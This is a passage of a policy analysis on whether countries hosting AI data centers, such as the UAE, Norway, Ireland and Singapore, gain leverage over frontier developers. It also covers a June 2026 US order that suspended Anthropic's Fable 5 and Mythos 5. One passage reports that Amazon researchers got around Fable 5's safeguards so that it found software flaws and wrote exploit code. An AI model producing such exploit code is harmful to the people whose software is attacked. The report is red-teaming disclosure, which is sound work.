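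The cost of protection could erase the UAE's advantage over other locations, which was small to begin with. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site there was worth about $350 million more than one in Texas before the war. If the building and power connection cost $1.25 billion, as in the earlier example, reinforcement that raised that cost by 28 percent would cancel the advantage. The government could pay for the reinforcement, but that would be another subsidy to the developer.

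Spreading the project out would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but it might make the sites less useful for the largest training runs, which need many chips working closely together. It would do little to protect OpenAI from the UAE government, which would have authority over every site.

The war has not driven the developers away. State-backed companies kept building in Abu Dhabi after taking measures to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain still planned more than six gigawatts of capacity and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. G42 and OpenAI both said work on Stargate UAE was going well, although neither would have much reason to announce doubts while raising money.

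### Who uses the site that OpenAI chose in Norway?

Norway has about 5.6 million people, cheap hydropower and a cool climate. In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, its first European data-center project, near the Arctic town of Narvik. The plan was for 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with another 290 megawatts possible later. Nscale would design and build the site and own it jointly with the Norwegian industrial group Aker.

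OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* says the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers for the computing. The announcement contains one benefit specifically for Norwegians: local start-ups and researchers would get priority access to computing power. That commitment came from Aker and Nscale, not OpenAI. The announcement mentions no condition about the safety of OpenAI's models.

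OpenAI never signed the agreement to rent capacity at Stargate Norway. Microsoft took the capacity instead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the campus. Nscale (2026) said that Microsoft's new agreement added more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips, for delivery in 2027.

Some reports still connect the site with OpenAI. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) named OpenAI as the customer as late as September. This may reflect the original plan, or OpenAI's statement that it would use computers in Norway through Microsoft. Either way, a Norwegian official who wanted something from OpenAI would have to put pressure on Nscale, which sells computing to Microsoft, which sells it to OpenAI.

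The site is also unfinished. The building contractor had agreements for three buildings totaling 100 megawatts and expected to complete them in 2027. A photograph in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) shows the campus under construction. Norway could still delay the project, but it does not yet have a full campus to shut down.

#### Could Norway ask for more?

The Narvik project's 230 megawatts is less than 1 percent of Norway's record electricity demand, which *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026) puts at about 25 gigawatts. A larger project would depend much more on the government's goodwill. Nscale has applied for a gigawatt of grid capacity for a site in Helgeland, farther south, and is waiting in the grid operator's queue.

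That site would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Norway's energy regulator expects the country to have a surplus of only 11 terawatt-hours in 2029, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *The data centre industry*. The government would have good reason to be selective about who gets the power, and could in principle favor companies that accept safety conditions.

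The ministry's main objectives concern jobs, energy, the environment and the security of digital services, and nothing in them suggests that it plans to do so. The strategy covers the physical data center but not the software and services that run inside it.

### What does Norway know about its data centers?

Norway began to regulate data centers as an industry in January 2025, and operators of sites above 500 kilowatts had until July to register. That threshold is low, since the Narvik campus would be 460 times as large. Operators must report their name, the site's location and electrical capacity, and the services they provide there. They must also name a representative who can go to the site and has the knowledge and authority to deal with officials.

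This register would help a government that wanted to supervise AI, which would at least know which buildings are large enough to matter and whom to call. But operators have to name only certain clients, such as public authorities, and the published requirements don't make them report whether a customer is training a frontier model.

Norway requires data-center operators to estimate how much power they use for mining cryptocurrency, but asks nothing else about what the computers are doing. The government asks because it considers mining a poor use of electricity and is working to prevent it. A similar question about AI training would be easy to add. Operators that only rent out space might not know the answer, but the law could require them to ask their customers.

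#### Does the AI Act apply in Norway?

The AI Act does not yet apply in Norway through the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA's members still have to add it to their agreement with the EU, and Norway has to pass its own law. The government missed an earlier target for the law to take effect in late summer 2026, and in August 2026 it hoped to introduce a bill in spring 2027. The timing depends partly on negotiations with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

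On 30 October, the Norwegian government opened a consultation on how to bring the latest amendments to the EU's AI Act into national law. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) notes that the consultation changes no existing rule and that Norway had no vote when the EU adopted the Act.

The delay matters less for frontier models than it might seem, because Norwegians already benefit from the tests the Act requires if a developer sells them the same model it sells in the EU. Norway will add little leverage by adopting the Act, though it may gain a clearer right to information and a regulator responsible for using that right.

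It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company runs in Narvik only for its own researchers. Norway could close any gap now by writing its own rule for such models in its data centers, but once it adopts the Act, it may face the same limits on national rules as EU members do.

### Why does Ireland regulate American technology companies?

Ireland, with about 5.5 million people, has far more data centers than its residents need. Its Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. The 2024 figure was about 7 terawatt-hours, or an average of roughly 800 megawatts. Most of this computing is probably ordinary cloud services, so the total is a poor measure of how much frontier developers would lose if Ireland closed the sites.

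Strain on the grid eventually led Ireland to set conditions for new data centers. The national grid operator stopped accepting most new data centers around Dublin, and in December 2025 the energy regulator published rules for new connections. A large data center must now provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand. After a transition period of several years, it must also cover 80 percent of its annual electricity use with new renewable power from Ireland.

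These conditions are expensive. At an assumed price of $1.5 million per megawatt, generators for a 100-megawatt site would cost $150 million. That is three times the cost of the safety tests in the earlier examples, although the owner gets useful equipment and can earn something by selling electricity. Ireland could demand this much because more companies wanted to build there than the grid could supply.

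#### Where does Ireland's power over developers come from?

Ireland has had more influence over AI through its data protection regulator than through its data centers. The GDPR makes that regulator the main supervisor of companies whose European headquarters are in Ireland, including Google, Meta and X. OpenAI also set up its European company in Dublin.

In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. That August, the regulator took X to court for using European users' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. X agreed to stop using about three months' worth of those posts and made the commitment permanent in September.

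In this case, Ireland changed what went into the training of a major AI model by applying a law that covered around 450 million people. The location of the computers did not matter. A company that moved its headquarters to escape the Irish regulator would have faced another regulator with the same rules.

The effects were limited, however. Meta started training on public posts in 2025, after changing its notices and giving people a better way to object. X's promise covered only the posts from those three months, and Ireland's regulator opened a new investigation into Grok's training data in April 2025.

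Ireland is also awkwardly placed to supervise these companies because it depends on them for revenue. Corporation tax provides more than a quarter of the government's tax revenue, and ten companies pay more than half of that corporation tax. Ireland collects most of that money because of the companies' headquarters, patents and profits rather than because of their data centers.

The best-known sign of this dependence is Ireland's response to a 2016 European Commission order to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government spent eight years arguing in court that it should not have to take the money, and lost. It wanted to protect its reputation as a predictable place for foreign companies, which it valued more than a single payment.

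The GDPR provides a partial remedy by letting regulators in other countries take disputes over Ireland's draft decisions to a joint European board. In 2023, Ireland's regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but did not want to fine it. The board, which represents regulators from across the European market, overruled Ireland on the fine, and Ireland then issued a final decision fining Meta €1.2 billion.

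Ireland will not have the same role for frontier models under the AI Act, because the Commission enforces those rules itself. This removes the conflict of interest, but also one of the few ways a small country could have influenced a frontier developer.

### What did Singapore gain by stopping construction?

Singapore has about six million residents and little spare land. In 2019, its government stopped allowing new data centers because of their demand for power and space. Data centers already used about 7 percent of the country's electricity.

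After the halt ended in January 2022, Singapore's government held a competition for new sites instead of going back to approving them one by one. Applicants had to design very efficient buildings and show what they would contribute to the country's economy. The government received more than 20 proposals and in 2023 chose four, totaling about 80 megawatts. The winners included Microsoft and a group with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

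Singapore set a strict condition on efficiency, which the industry measures as a data center's total power use divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. The maximum ratio was 1.3, so a site with 30 megawatts of computing equipment could draw no more than 39 megawatts. At a ratio of 1.5, it would need 45. Saving those six megawatts would be worth about $8 million a year at $150 per megawatt-hour, which would offset some of the owner's cost of meeting the condition.

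In 2024, the government announced that it would allow at least 300 more megawatts of data-center capacity. A second competition, which opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts on stricter terms. The maximum ratio fell to 1.25, and half of a site's power had to come from approved green sources.

Singapore had bargaining power because places for new data centers there were scarce and desirable. It already had more than 1,400 megawatts of data centers, excellent undersea cables and many corporate customers nearby. If a company refused the conditions, its place would go to a competitor. Threatening that is more believable than threatening to close a site that is already running.

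#### Where did the other data centers go?

Many companies built in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. The market research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data-center capacity there in 2021. Three years later, the total was more than 1,000 megawatts, including projects still under construction or only committed. Singapore's first competition had awarded about 80 megawatts.

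Malaysia has attracted Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and some data centers there are on former palm-oil land. Some are used to train AI models, while others can serve customers in Singapore, where land and power are scarce and expensive (GZERO Media, 2026). Requests from Singapore take only slightly longer to reach Johor than to reach a data center within the city.

Singapore's halt was only one cause of Johor's growth, since Johor also had cheaper land and electricity and demand for computing was rising everywhere. But the episode shows that a strict host should expect to lose data centers to a neighbor with room for them. Singapore could tolerate this loss because it wanted to protect its own grid. A safety rule would fail if the same thing happened, because a dangerous model in Johor is no safer for Singaporeans than one in Singapore.

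Singapore's neighbor Johor may become stricter too. In 2024 it set up a committee to examine data-center projects, which reportedly rejected almost 30 percent of applications in its first months, mainly to protect water and power supplies. If Singapore and Johor asked for the same safety conditions, a developer would have to go much farther away to avoid them.

### Has any host traded a site for an AI safety commitment?

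No clear example is public. The closest case is probably Britain, which is too large to count as a small host. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government that covered possibly investing in data centers and sharing more technical information with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

The memorandum was voluntary, though, and the institute had already tested OpenAI's models before release, so Britain did not need a data center to get this cooperation. The later pause of Stargate UK is no reason to think OpenAI would end the cooperation.

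Hosts may not have asked for such commitments, or they may have lacked the power to get them. The first explanation fits the evidence better for Ireland and Singapore, which both set costly conditions on new sites and found companies willing to accept them. Singapore also had the expertise to ask for safety tests, since it designated a national AI Safety Institute in 2024. It could have used its competition for new sites to reward developers that cooperated with the institute, but the published conditions were about energy and the economy.

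Governments have understandable reasons for this choice. Local voters can see a data center's demand for power, while the danger from a model is the same wherever the model runs. If a country gave up investment to improve safety, most of the benefit would go to foreigners. The planning and energy officials who approve data centers are also unlikely to know much about testing AI.

The UAE was in a weaker position because it needed Washington's approval for chips and was competing to attract developers. It could have asked OpenAI for tests costing $50 million, a small sum beside a $30 billion project. Demanding that OpenAI restrict its strongest models would have been much harder, since the American government also wanted the project and might have objected.

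Norway's experience is hard to interpret. OpenAI left the original arrangement even though the published plan contained no safety demand, so the site cannot have been essential to OpenAI. Microsoft then took the space, which suggests that Norway had something valuable to offer. Norway might have been able to set a condition for whichever company came, but a demanding one would probably have sent them all to Sweden.

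Small countries compete for data centers, so it is risky for one to make demands first. Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026, and Mauritius and Costa Rica also want AI data centers, according to GZERO Media. Trinidad's government expected more than 5,000 jobs. Critics there asked what the country would get in return for so much electricity and water.

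Transformer reported in 2024 that countries with more computing would have more influence over safety rules, copyright and how the chips are used. There has been little opportunity to test this so far, because the first buildings of Stargate UAE are only just complete and the new chips for Narvik will arrive in 2027. The absence of safety commitments is therefore better evidence of governments' priorities when they approved the projects than of what they could demand once a developer relied on the sites.

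### Could a host ask for access to the best models instead?

Proponents of hosting often recommend a different trade, in which a country offers sites and power and a developer guarantees that the country's government and companies can use the best models. Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos models to selected organizations shows why a country might want this guarantee, since one that can't buy the strongest model may be unable to protect itself from someone who has it.

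Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues for such guarantees. It recommends that "middle powers," countries with some influence but no realistic chance of building frontier models, import AI under long-term agreements between their governments and the developers. An agreement would define what the government receives and set the terms for local businesses. Data centers in the country would be one part of a larger arrangement that also included remote access to models abroad.

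Leicht thinks ordinary subscriptions are too fragile for this purpose, because a developer can change its prices or withdraw a model. He distinguishes three dangers. A developer might gradually raise its prices, which a country can resist by making it easy to switch to a competitor. It might reduce supply when computing power is scarce, for example to free chips for a training run. Or it might cut the country off completely.

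Hosting helps most when supply is short. Suppose an agreement gives residents first use of a 100-megawatt site. At the spending levels in the previous section's example, a country of five million would need less than 2 megawatts. Even if its demand grew tenfold, it would need less than a fifth of the site. The guarantee would therefore burden the developer very little in normal times, so a small host could realistically request it.

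Hosting offers much less protection from a complete cutoff. The country would still have the chips, but it would need the weights to run the model, and the developer could delete them or refuse to send newer ones. Leicht recommends a fallback, such as a less advanced model from a trusted ally, along with secure data centers for the most sensitive government work.

The phrase "best models" would also need a careful definition. A promise that covered only models on public sale would add little to what customers can already buy. Including restricted models would make it valuable, but the developer might reasonably refuse to let a foreign government use a system that could find weaknesses in other countries' software. As a compromise, the developer could give named agencies supervised access for defense, with the same limits that apply to its other selected partners.

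Asking for access can make it harder for a government to ask for safety, because both requests rely on the same threat. A government that has used its bargaining power to get a model early may not want to delay the model for tests. But early access can also help with safety if the agreement extends it to a national safety institute, whose researchers could then test the model before the country's hospitals and ministries began to depend on it.

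#### Does any signed deal guarantee access?

None of the published terms for the projects in the UAE and Norway guarantees access to a developer's best models, though the contracts may contain unpublished terms that do.

Among the small hosts, the UAE comes closest to guaranteed access to the best models. OpenAI said in 2025 that the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has said that the project will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. But that capacity does not give the UAE a right to use those models, and OpenAI could meet the nationwide promise with a model well behind its best.

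In Norway, local start-ups and researchers were promised priority access to computing time. They could use it to run open-weight models, but it gave them no right to use OpenAI's own models. Since the change of tenant, it is unclear how much of that promise remains.

Leicht says that most of OpenAI's Stargate projects are too limited to supply a whole economy. He thinks the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal may be the closest to the agreements he recommends, but it has stalled.

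A country can also get access without hosting a data center. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, agreed with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to its secondary schools, and the announcement did not include a data center. OpenAI gained young users and a showcase for its product. If a developer already wants to sell a model, a country may only need to be a willing customer. Hosting would matter more for a model that the developer is reluctant to share, but no public agreement yet covers such a model.

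### The four countries compared

| | Footprint | Residents | What the government asked for | What it got | Who set the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Buildings for 200 MW complete; 5 GW planned | 11 million | Advanced chips and American partners | Both, after promising to cut AI ties with China and invest in the US | Mainly Washington |
| Norway | 230 MW planned near Narvik, partly under construction | 5.6 million | Registration, secure data centers and local jobs | Oversight of the buildings, and Microsoft as a tenant in place of OpenAI | Norway for the buildings, the companies for their use |
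| Ireland | About 800 MW in average use, probably mostly ordinary cloud services | 5.5 million | Backup power and renewable electricity for new sites | Rules that companies must meet to connect; separately, limits on AI training data under EU law | Ireland for electricity, the EU for data |
| Singapore | More than 1.4 GW of all kinds | 6 million | Efficient buildings, green power and economic benefits | Companies that competed to meet its terms, while much of the growth went to Johor | Singapore |

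## What happens when the developer's home government steps in?

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for finding and fixing software flaws. By the end of Friday, no customer could use either version, because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using them.

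### How did the United States switch off two models?

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. From then on, the company needed a license to let any foreign national use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A willful violation of American export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

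Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on sale could do the same. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models could be, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

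Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also promised to give officials more access to major new models and their safeguards before release. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation.

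Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but stops more harmless programming requests. The company relaunched the same version of Fable 5 worldwide, so a filter prompted by a concern in Washington also affects programmers in other countries. The Brussels Effect is supposed to spread EU rules in the same way.

### What could Europe do about it?

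The European Commission protested mildly. On 14 June, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day, Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*) and said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. Neither official threatened to retaliate.

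The Commission then held talks with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

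The EU's power to exclude products gave it no leverage here. Lutnick had already kept Fable 5 out of Europe, so the EU could not threaten to do the same. It could have threatened to exclude Anthropic's older models, but the company could not give Europeans what they wanted without breaking American law.

The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections earns $2.4 billion of its $16 billion annual profit in the EU. Suppose the EU were certain to exclude it for a year if it obeyed Washington, and defying Washington might cost it a year's profit everywhere. It would obey if it put the chance of that larger loss above 15 percent. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which would matter a lot to the people making the decision.

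Americans had more direct ways to object. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick, and an American customer with employees in Canada sued. It is unclear why the administration changed its mind, but the published terms were between Anthropic and the US government.

Europe may have been lucky that the shutdown also affected Americans. If developers learn to check users' nationality, the next order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers, and fewer people in the United States would have a reason to complain. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, already recommends identifying which employees and contractors are foreign nationals and which models those people can use.

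Mythos 5, which went to a known list of organizations, shows what this could look like. American organizations began to get it back in June, but ENISA started testing it only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Anthropic also did not give that model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It gave no public reason, and the institute had just tested a new OpenAI model, so this may have been a one-off.

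### Would servers in Europe have made a difference?

When Fable 5 launched, Amazon offered it to cloud customers through two data-center regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business. On the night of the order, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to an Amazon notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). The notice appeared at 3:26 a.m. Stockholm time, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

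Lutnick's letter covered three kinds of transaction, so hosting the model on local servers would not avoid it. Sending the model from Virginia to Sweden would be an export. Letting a Norwegian use it in Sweden could be a "reexport," which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines to include releasing technology to a person from a third country. Letting another Swede use it could be an "in-country transfer," which the bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in an item's use or user within the same foreign country.

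Lawyers disagree about whether the government can apply these rules to a chatbot, because the user receives answers but never the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Rozenshtein, however, considers the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The government could also argue that a foreign company can use a large number of a model's answers to train an imitation of it.

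If the skeptics are right, hosting could make a country's access less secure. A service in Virginia sends only answers to Swedish users, but a service in Stockholm needs a copy of the weights there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether chatting with a model counts as releasing technology, but says that access to the weights probably does. American export law would then apply more clearly to hosting the model in Sweden than to serving Swedes from Virginia.

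Sweden could in theory have seized the servers and tried to keep the model running. It would have needed usable weights and engineers who knew the system, and it would have had to act before Amazon did. Threatening to close the data center would have been easier, but the companies would still have faced American penalties if they gave in.

### What other holds does the United States have over hosts?

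American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and the US government can require a license to export them. It can do this quietly through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for something. The letter to Anthropic was of this kind, and the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government can also act quickly. A senior official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

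The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licensing. Most of western Europe was in the top tier, while much of eastern Europe was in the second, along with the UAE and Singapore. The default limit for second-tier countries was about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027, although approved companies could have exceeded the limit. The planned Stargate UAE campus alone would hold 40 times that number. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and made individual deals instead, including one in which the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

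Licenses mainly control chips that a host has yet to receive. For chips already abroad, the US government can give orders to the American companies that run them. International law generally lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct in other countries. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, requires American cloud companies to hand over data under valid legal orders even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

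#### How much foreign computing do American companies run?

For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched for data-center projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and reviewing the information by hand. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services.

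American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects described as for AI, the American share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Companies from the host country operated projects worth only 11 percent of the total value.

Projects with no identified operator account for 36 percent of the investment, so the American share could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of them has an American operator, to 84 percent, if all of them do. The sample probably also misses many Chinese data centers, and investment is only a rough guide to computing power.

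Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's large-scale data-center capacity is in the United States. They concluded that the US government might have a legal claim over 76 percent of world capacity, or 80 percent of capacity for AI. Epoch AI's more recent figures put 72 percent of AI computing in the United States and 10 percent in China. If American companies run 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent, about 82 percent of AI computing is either in the United States or run by American companies elsewhere.

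A host country can have a legal claim without having control. If it forbids an American company to obey an order from Washington, the company has to break one country's law or the other's. The company is likely to obey Washington, because its headquarters, executives and largest market are usually in the United States. A host could avoid this problem by using a local operator, but it would probably still need American chips. Every AI project in the sample whose chips are known used American designs.

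### Has American pressure changed the EU's digital rules?

The US government can also pressure the regulator directly. In February 2025, Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules unfairly burdened American companies. That August, he threatened such countries with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. A market state with many data centers has more to lose from the chip restrictions, since it needs a steady supply of new chips to keep its data centers competitive.

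The EU made some concessions. In a joint statement that August, it promised not to charge network usage fees, which would have made large internet companies help pay for telecom networks, and both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". But the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. In September, it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, after a short delay that press reports linked to the trade talks.

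In November, Lutnick suggested in Brussels that the United States could lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminum if the EU changed its digital rules. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called this blackmail. In December, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US government then threatened restrictions on European service companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, and barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country.

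The pressure continued in February 2026, when the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to lobby against foreign laws that require data to stay in a country. But the same month, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. He could still use other trade laws, though most are slower or more limited.

The effect of the home government's intervention on the AI Act is hard to isolate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU adopted a delay in July 2026. But European companies and several member states had also asked for one. The duties for frontier models and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule.

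A government with a smaller market may give in faster. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

The Commission also responded by trying to depend less on the United States. In early June 2026, it presented a technological sovereignty package that included the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, officials feared that the White House might cut off essential services. The Anthropic order came about ten days later.

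A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a harder test of the AI Act. The US government might treat it as an attack on an American company, as it did with the fines on Google and X. The current administration is less certain to defend Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk.

### Why hasn't ASML given the Netherlands more leverage?

The Netherlands already has a stronger chokepoint than any data-center host is likely to get. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Nvidia's AI chips depend on these machines.

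Yet the United States has had more influence over ASML's sales than the Netherlands has had over American technology policy. After American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's license to ship one of these machines to China when it expired in 2019. In 2023, after more American pressure, it began requiring licenses for some of the company's older machines. ASML did not want to lose this business, and China still provided more than a third of its sales in 2024.

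One reason is that ASML's machines contain American technology. The company's San Diego subsidiary makes their light sources, and the US government claims the right to control some foreign products made with American parts or know-how. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defense. If the Netherlands carried out a threat to stop selling the machines to American allies, ASML would suffer immediately, while chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had.

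The Dutch did get something for cooperating. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls. The Dutch government could keep issuing its own licenses, as long as Washington could accept its decisions. But in June 2026, Lutnick's order on Fable 5 applied to Dutch citizens like everyone else.

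China has used a chokepoint more successfully. In October 2025, it announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, it reached a truce with the United States. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could make that threat because it controlled most of the supply chain itself and was willing to risk a serious dispute.

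A host whose data centers use American chips, often under American management, is much more like the Netherlands than like China.

### Could hosts gain leverage over the United States?

Brookings warned in August 2026 that the United States might have to take host countries' wishes into account in a crisis if training clusters that are slow and expensive to replace became concentrated abroad. Its paper compares this with American dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, although it doubts that data centers will ever become as concentrated as chip production. The United States might also have to promise to defend its hosts. For a small country in a dangerous region, that promise could be worth more than influence over an AI company.

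The paper sets out questions for a nine-month research project, so the scenario it describes is hypothetical. No single foreign host yet provides a large share of an American frontier developer's total computing capacity. But the warning is plausible, because gigawatt campuses are much harder to replace than a few scattered servers.

Some Europeans want to create this kind of dependence. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that Europe should build computing capacity quickly because developers are short of it. If American companies needed Europe's data centers as well as its customers, restrictions like the June order would hurt them more and become less likely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly suggests contracts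 for access, tied to data-center investment and backed by trade threats.

The plan relies on companies to pass the pressure on to their own government. As evidence that this can work, AI Frontiers points out that the US government let Nvidia sell chips to China because China was such an important market. China's control of rare earths may also have influenced that decision. The June order is less encouraging, since the government accepted serious harm to Anthropic and its American customers. But that harm may be part of why the order lasted less than three weeks.

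Trade threats would put pressure on the US government directly rather than through the companies. The EU could restrict American services or exports in response to an order like Lutnick's without hosting more data centers than it does now. The EU's own economy would suffer too, which is one reason it chose to negotiate in 2025.

### Would the United States keep critical training at home?

A government that took the Brookings warning seriously could act before the dependence developed. The United States has done so with chips, using subsidies and the threat of tariffs to get more factories at home, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has committed $165 billion to sites in Arizona.

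Keeping AI training at home would be easier, because most of it probably already happens there and training does not have to be near customers. The Commerce Department could require a license before a developer moved the weights of an unreleased model abroad, or could bar frontier training as a condition of chip exports. The government could still let companies serve foreign customers from foreign sites. Brookings proposes this kind of division, in which the work a country may host depends on its laws, security and relations with the United States.

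A rule that kept training at home would cost developers mainly through delay. In the Carnegie model, opening an American site a year late reduces its value by $543 million per 100 megawatts, or about $5.4 billion for a gigawatt campus. A developer could lose that much under such a rule if power were available sooner in the Gulf or Canada. Some American counties have already stopped approving data centers, although the United States still connects them to power faster than most other countries do. The administration has supported large campuses in the Gulf, so it does not seem to regard the leverage that host countries gain as an urgent danger.

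If the United States kept training at home, host countries would be left mostly with inference. Some of it would serve local customers, whom a market state can already protect through its own rules. The rest would serve people in other countries. Closing those sites could still hurt the developer, but it could switch some of its research computers at home to serving customers. That would delay its next model but let it keep most of its customers.

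The host would also lose its main advantage over a market regulator, the ability to inspect or stop a model before its release, because the model would never be on its territory.

How much influence host countries keep depends on where the home government draws the line between training and inference. Developers can do much of reinforcement learning on computers far from the main cluster. They also use finished models to write code and generate data for the next generation. Brookings counts inference for research as part of frontier development. If American rules allowed that work to go abroad, hosts would keep some influence over how developers build new models. If the rules kept it at home, developers would need more American electricity and land, which are already hard to get.
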